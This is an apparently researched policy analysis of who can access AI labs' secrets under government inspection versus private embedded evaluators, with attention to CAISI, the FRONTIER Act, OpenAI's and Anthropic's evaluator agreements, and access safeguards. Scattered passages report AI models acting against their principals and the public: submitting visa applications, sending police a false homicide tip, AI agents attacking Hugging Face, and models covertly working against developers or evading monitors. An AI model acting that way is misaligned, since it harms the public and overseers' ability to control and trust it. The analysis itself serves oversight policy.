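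The Associated Press story about CAISSI's informal reporting line, carried by ABC News, relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions and change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and possibly more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

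In August the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026). The change followed a Census Bureau report with ties to a think tank aligned with Trump. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding.

Once a finding reaches the White House, the public may have more trouble getting it. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers, and the Presidential Records Act lets a departing president restrict access to trade secrets in White House records for up to 12 years.

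### The task force and the intelligence agencies

The inspector's report would also interest the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

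Several of these people have other jobs in which a lab's secrets would be useful. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the Pentagon buys AI. Ferguson's commission can investigate the same companies for anticompetitive or deceptive conduct.

Michael will also build the system through which labs warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach. Its leaders say that reporting incidents is "not optional", but *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that their statement named no penalty for failing to report. The leaders also have not said who else will be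 able to read the reports.

The law gives Clayton a claim to some findings even without the task force. Under the National Security Act, the Director of National Intelligence has access to intelligence related to national security that any federal agency collects, unless the president directs otherwise or another law forbids it. Whether a safety inspector's report counts as "intelligence" is debatable, but the Act's definition of national intelligence includes information about threats to people and property in the United States, which would likely cover a finding that a model can shut down a water supply.

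Executive Order 12333, the main order governing the intelligence agencies, limits what they can keep about Americans, including most American companies. It makes an exception for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including information about companies. Evidence that a Chinese spy had approached the lab's staff would easily qualify. Information about the change in training probably would not, unless a foreign government was trying to steal it.

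### Congress

A committee of Congress with authority over the subject can subpoena the agency, the inspector or the lab. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress. Courts have also refused to let companies block a committee's access on the ground that the documents contain trade secrets. In a 1980 case about the Federal Trade Commission, an appeals court in Washington said it had to presume committees would handle such material responsibly.

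If a congressional committee discloses a lab's confidential information, the lab has almost no remedy. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that he could not be questioned or prosecuted for it. Members also see classified information without a security clearance.

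These powers matter more from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and their committees. Lawmakers were already criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August, when *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on secret talks between officials and companies about safety measures. An administration could withhold a finding from a committee for a long time. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. A lab cannot claim executive privilege, so a committee might get the finding faster by demanding the lab's copy.

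The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give Congress information without a subpoena, including an annual report on serious safety incidents starting by January 2028. The report would leave out companies' names and secrets, but removing the names would offer little protection. There are only three to six leading American companies, so a reader who follows the news could often guess which one had the incident.

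The second is much more detailed. If the Commerce Secretary ordered a developer to stop using a dangerous model, four committees would have to receive the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment within three days. The secretary could put sensitive parts in a classified annex. In the water utility example, the committees could learn about the training change if the assessment mentioned it.

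### States, courts and the public

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to limit incident reports to staff with a "specific need to know". But it would also let any state attorney general opt in to receive the same reports, so one report could go to as many as 50 more offices. The bill does not require states to protect the reports as strictly, although it would allow the department to make rules for sending them securely.

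Attorneys general could also opt in to receive the private verifiers' assessment reports, but the bill is unclear about which version they would get. One clause has the company send them a redacted copy, while another lets them receive the complete reports that verifiers submit to the department. The explicit right to ask for the full text does not extend to the states. State officials who think a company has removed too much can ask the department to review the redactions.

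The bill exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption does not cover incident reports, so to withhold those the department would have to rely on the Act's ordinary exceptions, including the one for trade secrets. The exemption also applies only to federal law, so a journalist could ask a state attorney general for the state's copy of a report under that state's public records law, which might have weaker exceptions.

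California has already dealt with the second problem. Since January 2026, state law has required large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it exempts those reports from public records requests. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The FRONTIER Act would probably block California from enforcing the reporting duty, since it would stop states from imposing their own incident reporting rules on developers and give them the opt-in in return.

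Private litigants would find it harder to get inspectors' findings. Under a 1951 Supreme Court decision, *Touhy v. Ragen*, an agency can forbid its employees to answer a subpoena without permission, and the litigant then has to challenge the agency's refusal. In criminal cases, though, prosecutors have to give defendants evidence that could help them. If someone accused of attacking a water utility said that the model did it without instructions, and prosecutors had an inspector's report describing similar attacks, they would have to hand over the relevant part, usually under a court order limiting who could read it.

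The public would be the last to see what inspectors find. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, agencies have been able to withhold commercial information that a company keeps private, at least if the government promised confidentiality. An agency can still publish its own conclusions, but CAISI has stopped doing so. A finding could therefore reach dozens of officials without the public hearing about it.

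### What four existing systems allow

The federal government already collects valuable company secrets for other purposes, and Congress has written different sharing rules for each.

| System | State officials | Committees of Congress | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examination | State bank regulators, routinely | Yes | Foreign bank regulators that agree to confidentiality |
| Foreign investment review | When national security requires it | Yes, with extra protection for company secrets | Allies and partners, when national security requires it |
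| Export licensing | No specific rule | Yes, if the chair or senior minority member asks | No specific rule, beyond release in the national interest |
| Merger filings | Only if the companies consent | Yes | Only if the companies consent |

Bank regulators share the most information, through standing agreements with one another. Several agencies often supervise parts of the same banking group, and without sharing, each would have to ask for the same documents. Congress has let banks keep their legal privilege when one federal agency passes material to another, but it has set stricter rules for customers' records. A bank regulator that sends these records to an agency that does not supervise banks generally has to certify that they are relevant to a law enforcement inquiry and tell the customer within 14 days. An AI law could include a similar notice rule, so that a lab would be told when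 its secrets went to a new agency.

The review of foreign investments is the closest match to AI inspection, since it involves both trade secrets and national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that can recommend blocking a foreign purchase of an American company, may not publish what companies file. It can share the information with other American authorities and with allies, but only as far as national security requires and under confidentiality terms. A congressional committee that wants proprietary information about a particular company must promise to keep it confidential, unless the company consents to its release. The weak point is that the chair of CFIUS, the Treasury Secretary, decides when sharing is necessary. The Secretary also sits on the Super Intelligence Force.

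The export licensing law lets the senior minority member of the relevant committee request information, so the minority party does not need the majority to ask for it. The committee may not release confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. This restriction on release would be a good rule for AI findings, although the only real sanction for breaking it would be political.

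Merger law has the strictest limits on sharing with states. In 1985 two federal appeals courts ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could not give companies' merger filings to state attorneys general, even though states also enforce competition law. Federal agencies now ask companies for permission, and companies often agree because separate investigations are slow and expensive. A strict federal rule can also lead states to collect the same secrets themselves, as Washington and Colorado did in 2025 when they passed laws requiring many companies to send the state a copy of their federal filing.

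The best rule for AI labs would probably combine the security purpose from foreign investment review, the notice requirement from banking law and the limits on committees from export law. None of these would stop CISA from getting the warning about water utilities.

### Passing it on again

Each recipient of a finding could share it further. Governments usually control this by requiring recipients to get consent from the agency that produced a document before giving it to anyone else. The Fed's ownership of its examination findings has much the same effect.

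Until 2010, the default rule was that an American agency needed the originator's consent to pass a classified document to another agency. Now it can pass the document to another cleared American agency without asking, unless the originator has marked it as needing permission. Intelligence agencies use such a marking, "originator controlled", for their most sensitive reports. The 2010 change reflected complaints after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that agencies were withholding information from one another.

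A consent rule would work well for the training change. If CISA received it by accident, it would have to ask the inspectorate before sending it to the NSA, and the inspectorate could refuse. The rule would work badly for the warning, because a utility could be under attack while one agency waited for another's consent. The law could require consent for sharing technical secrets but let recipients pass on urgent warnings immediately, as long as they told the originator afterwards.

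The requirement for the originating agency's consent also has limits. The president can order the agency to agree, and a congressional committee with a subpoena does not need its consent.

### Allied governments

A British water company might use the same control system as an American one, so British officials would want the warning too. If the finding were classified, security agreements between the two countries would normally bar Britain from sharing it with a third country without American consent. A British journalist could still request it, but the UK Freedom of Information Act protects confidential information obtained from another state, subject to a public interest test.

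The existing agreements between AI institutes do not go nearly this far. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share information about the capabilities and risks of advanced models and to test models together. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year, but the companies had volunteered the models. A wider network of ten members, including Japan, Canada and the EU, started in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It works mostly on testing methods. Its first joint exercise used a model whose weights Meta had already published, so secrecy was not an issue. Neither arrangement obliges an institute to share what it learns inside a company.

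In the EU, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but it shares some information with the 27 member states. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, because it cannot get information about the model inside, it can ask the Commission's AI Office for help. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. The Commission must also tell the AI Board, where every member state has a seat, when it uses its main investigative powers against a model's developer.

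The confidentiality duty in Article 78 binds national authorities that receive the information, but it does not stop officials from exchanging information across borders or issuing warnings. The Act also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. An American lab's secrets could therefore pass from Brussels to a member state's regulator and then to another country, although each transfer would need a legal basis. Some regulators will protect the secrets better than others.

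### Could the government misuse what it learns?

The rules above mostly address the risk of careless recipients, but some labs will worry more about officials who use a finding as the government wants.

The government could favour a rival without leaking anything. An official who learned from inspectors that one lab was months ahead could find a safety reason to delay its next release. Officials already influence who gets the strongest models early. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, July 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary. The June executive order lets officials help choose these "trusted partners", and the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on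 AI and cybersecurity* notes that it gives no criteria for choosing them.

A 2022 executive order bars American spy agencies from intercepting foreign companies' trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. It does not address an official who helps one American company at another's expense, so in this respect American labs have less protection than foreign ones.

A more ordinary temptation is to use inspectors' findings to acquire capabilities. In June the president directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial technology for their missions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A test of whether a model can break into a water utility also shows how useful the model would be for attacking another country's. The NSA judges models' hacking ability and also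 has its own uses for it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers may have little insight into how the government evaluates their models and limited means to challenge the result, because the record is classified.

The best-supported worry is that officials could use inspectors' findings to punish a lab. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models, Trump told federal agencies to stop using them and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California blocked the measures the next month, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation, though an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The dispute did not involve inspections, but an inspector's file would have given officials more to use against the company. Emil Michael, who dealt with Anthropic for the Pentagon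 in that dispute, is now building the labs' reporting system.

The FRONTIER Act would both reduce and increase this risk. The executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe only through the act's emergency orders, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. But this limit would not apply if officials acted on another ground, such as export control. The first emergency order could also last up to 45 days, a long time when competitors release new models every few months, and during that time courts could hear only constitutional objections.

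Tax law protects better against political misuse. After President Nixon's White House sought tax information on his opponents, Congress required a president who wants someone's tax return to personally sign a written request, give a reason, and report such requests to a congressional committee every quarter. The same procedure could apply whenever the White House wanted a named company's technical secrets from AI inspections. Asking CAISI for them in an informal phone call would then be illegal. But agencies can still break strict laws. In November 2025 a federal judge found that the tax authority had illegally given immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers.

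The main argument against tight limits on sharing is that a finding cannot prevent harm if it doesn't reach the people who could act on it. By March 2000 the CIA knew that one of the future 11 September hijackers had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which could have looked for him, did not learn this until August 2001.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 illustrate the same point about AI. One of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Curi and colleagues report that the company had discovered incidents of this kind in late September. If an inspector had found them first and been allowed to tell only the Commerce Department, detectives might have kept following a false lead. The State Department and the Philadelphia police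 both needed to know, and a list of authorised recipients written in advance would probably have left out at least one of them.

In most cases the inspectorate could satisfy both sides by dividing the report. To protect utilities, CISA needs to know what the model can do and which control systems are vulnerable, but not how the lab trains its models. The hard case is a training change so simple that other developers could soon discover it by accident, or apply it to a model whose weights are already public. To warn rival labs what to avoid, the agency would then have to tell them how to do it.

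## Would private evaluators be a safer choice than government staff?

Private evaluators would probably protect a lab better than government staff against officials who want to use or spread its secrets. They offer little extra protection against spies, hackers or careless staff, and they add a new risk that secrets could pass between rival labs, because one organisation may work for several. They also depend on the lab's permission. Under the agreements now in force, the company limits what evaluators see and can remove evidence from what they publish, so some of the extra secrecy deprives the public of information.

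### The case for private evaluators

Leicht wants a few outsiders in each lab at all times, reading its logs, following its internal chat and asking to talk to executives. He thinks they should come from private organisations, for four reasons:

- Skill. The NSA can test models and the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, has talented people, but he doubts that either is up to this job. Private groups can hire faster and already do some of the best work in the field.
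- Turf wars. The White House, Treasury, Pentagon and Commerce Department all have some interest in running AI policy. If one of them built a team of inspectors and then lost the fight, it might refuse to hand the team over. A private evaluator could work for whoever won.
- Rapport. Evaluators know the labs' culture and many of their staff. Leicht predicts that if government specialists joined a safety team's chat channel, the channel would go quiet.
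- Separation. He considers embedding too intrusive for officials to do themselves, and points out that the Chinese Communist Party does it across much of its industry. A private evaluator cannot order a lab to do anything, so the government would have to make a separate decision before it could interfere.

The first two reasons hold up well. The Commerce Department's centre has a tiny budget. In October, after Leicht wrote, the administration created a new AI task force and planned to move some of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The rapport is also real, but it does not make secrets safer, because engineers who relax around an evaluator will tell it more.

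Separation from government matters most for confidentiality, and Leicht's own plan weakens it. He would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so he expects the White House to run the scheme largely by telephone. An official could ask an embedded evaluator about a lab's safety practices, and the evaluator could call someone in government who could intervene. The plan sets no limit on what officials could ask or whom they could tell. The evaluator might refuse a request, which gives the lab some protection, but phone calls leave fewer records than formal requests.

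Leicht proposes later tying the evaluators more closely to the government, through contracts or by turning some of them into federally funded research centres, which are private bodies that work mainly for the government. Either step would give officials a stronger claim to the evaluators' files.

### The case for government staff

A public agency answers to Congress, the courts and an inspector general, while a private evaluator answers to its board and its donors. Officials who leak trade secrets face a criminal law that does not cover most private evaluators. The government can also investigate someone's background much more thoroughly than a private employer can, and a statute could give government inspectors access to a lab without its consent.

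Congress could give private evaluators most of these advantages. It could extend the criminal penalties and background investigations to their staff, and the FRONTIER Act would already require the largest developers to hire a verifier. Leicht relies on such a mandate to answer the worry about capture, in which evaluators become too friendly with the companies they watch. He thinks capture is a much bigger problem while labs can choose whether to be evaluated, and that evaluators could be tougher once the government guaranteed their access. He concedes that they would still have blind spots, so the government would need some capable staff of its own to oversee them.

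Public accountability is harder to get from private evaluators such as METR, because voters have no say in who runs them. But private evaluators have lately told the public more than the government has. The Commerce Department's centre has stopped publishing its research, while METR has published several critical reviews of the labs' safety work this year.

None of these laws exists yet, so for now the comparison is between proposed government inspectors and private evaluators who are already working.

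### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is examining whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and it can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

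Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

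The terms on conversations are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. This rule improves security by keeping an engineer's casual remark about a training method out of print, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing an engineer's remark that managers ignored a warning, unless a document proves it or OpenAI confirms it.

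Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. This gives the lab some protection against spies, whereas a government inspector would be much harder to turn away. The screening could also let the lab reject a known critic on security grounds.

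Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can report the refusal publicly. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

However, while the committee will see Transluce's results about internal-only models, Transluce is not allowed to publish them. Bennett's main argument for supervising labs was that the worst risks will probably come from models that a company is still developing or using internally.

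In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw, but less obviously right for evidence that a model has misbehaved, because publicity may be the main reason the company fixes the problem quickly.

### Is it employee-level access?

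Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that all the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is a serious weakness, because the company would probably learn the identity of an employee who tried to report a danger.

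OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's frontier assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

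Some of OpenAI's limits make sense as security measures, whatever its reasons for them. After the reported break-in to its internal messaging system in 2023, the company has reason to worry about opening Slack to four outside organisations. But an evaluator reading those messages would learn what staff worry about when no outsider is asking, which a list of approved documents can't replace.

Apollo was unhappy with its access within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers think the team may be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned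 in September that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access and resources or if companies gave their findings little weight. Apollo can usefully complain in public, but a government inspector with legal powers could demand the missing records.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked in its September open letter for the same access that a company's internal assessors have, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to that. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report on Anthropic's announcement, the METR team's tools are roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed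 in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The News International lists METR among the forum's members, so an organisation that stood to gain access helped write the letter's conditions. Having several evaluators at each lab, as the letter proposes, would also increase the security risk. If each of OpenAI's four assessors sent six people, OpenAI would have 24 outsiders in sensitive areas, more than the 15 to 20 that the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banks.

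### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators get much of their information from a lab's employees, and the lab decides what those employees may say. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

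The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents. NPR reports that the three later said they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When the November agreements came out, Korbak called Sam Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

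Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still share information or use a channel that the rules forbid. We would need to see the messages and the rules to judge whether that happened and whether it deserved dismissal. But OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the investigation and chose the penalty in a dispute about contact with an organisation that had been investigating OpenAI. The three said in a letter that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, its remaining staff will probably be more careful with evaluators now.

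Under US law (12 U.S.C. 1831j), an insured bank may not fire employees for giving a federal banking agency information about a possible violation of law, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public health or safety. A similar rule for AI labs could easily protect employees who give information to government inspectors. Congress could extend it to private evaluators, but it would have to define which organisations qualify. Otherwise an employee could pass secrets to any friendly organisation and claim that it was an evaluator.

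### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

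METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The redactions probably protected algorithmic secrets, since a detailed account of how one lab uses AI to speed up its research would help other labs do the same. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on questions where even people with full access could reasonably disagree.

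For this assessment, Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, though its October announcement had suggested it could redact only material in a few agreed categories. METR may have done the work under separate terms, which would explain the difference. The embedded team's later reports should show whether the narrower rule holds.

With a government inspector instead of METR, the inspector's agency would have received all the evidence and had to protect it, and the public might have seen nothing. METR's report gave the public its conclusions, and the government got no more than that unless Anthropic briefed it separately. An administration deciding whether to restrict a lab's research would want the evidence behind those conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would provide such evidence by sending verifiers' full reports to the Commerce Department, but the reports could then be stolen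 from there too.

### Which risks change

The table compares government inspectors with private evaluators working under agreements like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Risk | Government inspectors | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment by a foreign intelligence service | Background investigation and continuous vetting | Screening by the evaluator and the lab |
| Remembering a training method | Hard to prevent | Equally hard to prevent |
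| Hacking | Agency networks hold copies | Lab devices hold most of the material, if evaluators work only on them |
| Sharing with other agencies | Easy, unless a statute limits it | Mostly under the lab's control |
| Use of findings to punish a lab | Officials already have the file | Officials have to ask for it |
| Loss of access after criticism | Unlikely if a statute guarantees access | Possible, because access is voluntary |
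| Purchase by a lab | Impossible | Possible |

Private evaluators have weaker protection in court than government staff. Unlike an agency, a private organisation cannot forbid its staff to answer a subpoena, although it can ask a judge to narrow the subpoena or restrict who reads the documents. A congressional committee could also subpoena the evaluator directly, without first fighting the administration.

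An evaluator that works for several labs is the biggest new target. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It now has a team inside Anthropic and is preparing to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A government inspectorate would also know how the labs compare, but it could call on the government's counterintelligence services. A non-profit funded by donations is unlikely to have comparable defences.

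METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits what any one dishonest employee could reveal. But a codename hides little from an outsider who knows that METR has only about five possible clients. For its spring report on four companies, METR gave each company a private report and let it approve which of its non-public information METR could disclose. This lets companies keep secrets out of the published report, but METR's researchers may still remember them when they start work at the next lab.

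Private evaluators can also have ties to governments. METR gives the EU's AI Office technical help, is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute, and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST. There is no sign that it has passed a lab's secrets to any of them. But a lab that prefers private evaluators because it distrusts foreign governments should ask for a written rule on what those partnerships cover.

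A subtler problem is that private evaluators can have financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, but companies give it free access to their models, and it could not do most of its work without that access. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic, is investing heavily alongside it in this kind of evaluation, so it would have a lot to lose from a serious dispute. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts models made by Anthropic's competitors.

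Labs can also invest in evaluators. Anthropic was among the investors in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, so it may own part of an organisation that studies another lab's models from inside. A minority stake would not normally entitle Anthropic to see a client's secrets. A purchase would be more dangerous, because the buyer would acquire the evaluator's files and employ the people who remember the rest. Former clients would find it hard to enforce contracts restricting how those people use what they remember. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire declined.

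OpenAI already has cooling-off periods for assessors. A similar rule for whole organisations could bar a lab from buying or investing in an evaluator for several years after the evaluator had worked for one of the lab's competitors. Investors in evaluation companies would object, since a sale to a lab is one of the most likely ways for them to make money. Non-profits such as METR and Transluce would lose very little from this rule.

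## How can inspectors see enough without being able to take it away?

A lab can make it hard for an inspector to take files, mainly by letting them work only on the lab's own machines. An inspector can still remember what they read, so the surest way to protect a training idea short enough to remember is not to show it. Newer techniques let an inspector check a fact without seeing the material behind it, but they work only for questions thought of beforehand. Most of these safeguards also give the lab control of the equipment, so it can watch the inspector work and limit what they see.

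### Reading without copying

The simplest safeguard is a reading room. The inspector leaves their phone outside and reads documents on a computer with no internet connection and no working ports. American courts already use this method in patent disputes between software companies. Under the model order of the federal court in Northern California, one side's source code sits on a secured computer in a secured room, where the other side's representatives can read and search it but not copy it. They can request paper copies of limited passages they need for court filings.

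A reading room stops bulk copying. It also keeps the lab's documents off the agency's network, so hackers who broke into the agency, as they did at the OCC, would find only what the inspector had written down. But the evidence stays with the company under inspection. If the agency wants to act a year later, the lab may have edited or deleted the document it needs. An expert at headquarters also can't give a second opinion without travelling to the lab.

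The agency could solve part of this by keeping a hash of each important file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. The agency can store hashes safely because nobody can work back from one to the contents of a long document. When the lab produces the file again, the agency can recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed. The lab could still claim to have lost the file, so the law should require it to keep a copy.

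### Controlling devices and accounts

An inspector who works at the lab every day needs more than a reading room. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out controls for private evaluators, and most of these controls would also suit government staff. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts.

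A company-managed laptop lets the lab's security team block uploads and portable drives, record which files the inspector opens, and disable the machine if someone steals it. METR's team at Anthropic already works on company equipment. This protects against hijacked personal devices and careless copying, but it doesn't stop an inspector from photographing the screen or talking about the work over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat dividing information into compartments as the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets.

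Compartments limit each inspector's access by role. Someone checking the lab's defences against theft would see security records but not training code. Someone testing for biological risks would see the model's answers but not the security records or the code. A dishonest inspector could then give away only one part of the lab's work. However, this weakens the supervision Bennett wants, in which a team comes to understand the whole company. Suppose a new training method changes how a model writes out its reasoning, and the lab's monitoring tools rely on the old style. An inspector who can see only the training team or only the monitoring team could easily miss the problem.

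A government inspector's accounts should also expire automatically, but renew by default until the agency ends the assignment. Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts its purpose among their main risks, and consider access to a lab's computing infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Without default renewal, an expiry date could end an investigation at a moment that suits the lab.

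For the most sensitive steps, the lab can require a second person's approval, as Anthropic already does for access to its weights. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit or deceive two people instead of one. If the second person works for the lab, they can refuse or stall. If both people work for the agency, the lab gets the same protection without a veto over the inspector, but the agency needs more staff.

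Either way, the rule slows work down, so it should cover only a few actions, such as moving weights, taking a document off the premises or making any change to a model. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, since it would let an attacker remove safety controls or insert a hidden backdoor. Inspectors seldom need that ability, because the lab can prepare an altered version for them to test.

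### Testing a model without holding its weights

Inspectors can do much of their testing through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers. In February 2023, Meta instead gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone soon published them on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Interface access still carries some risk, because a thief can train a rival model on many of another model's answers, a technique called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium for people who can only ask questions and high for people who can read the weights. A lab can reduce the risk by capping the number of questions, but this also limits how thoroughly an inspector can test.

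Asking a model questions is also a weak way to find out why it behaves as it does. For white-box work, the inspector can write a program that measures what happens inside the model, and lab staff can run it where the weights are stored and send back the measurements. The weights stay in place, but the lab learns exactly what the inspector is measuring.

This is a general problem with testing on a lab's servers. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator hands over the questions, and the lab might see the test in advance, or the lab hands over the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum write for Google, but a study cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the worry about leaked questions. It found strong evidence that about half of the 31 models it examined had been trained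 on leaked test questions. A lab may do this by accident, but its model will still look safer or more capable than it is.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Two organisations can each put something secret into the enclave, run an agreed program on both, and take out only the answer. The classic example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances.

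To test a model this way, the lab and the inspector would go through these steps:

1. They agree on the program and on who will receive the result.
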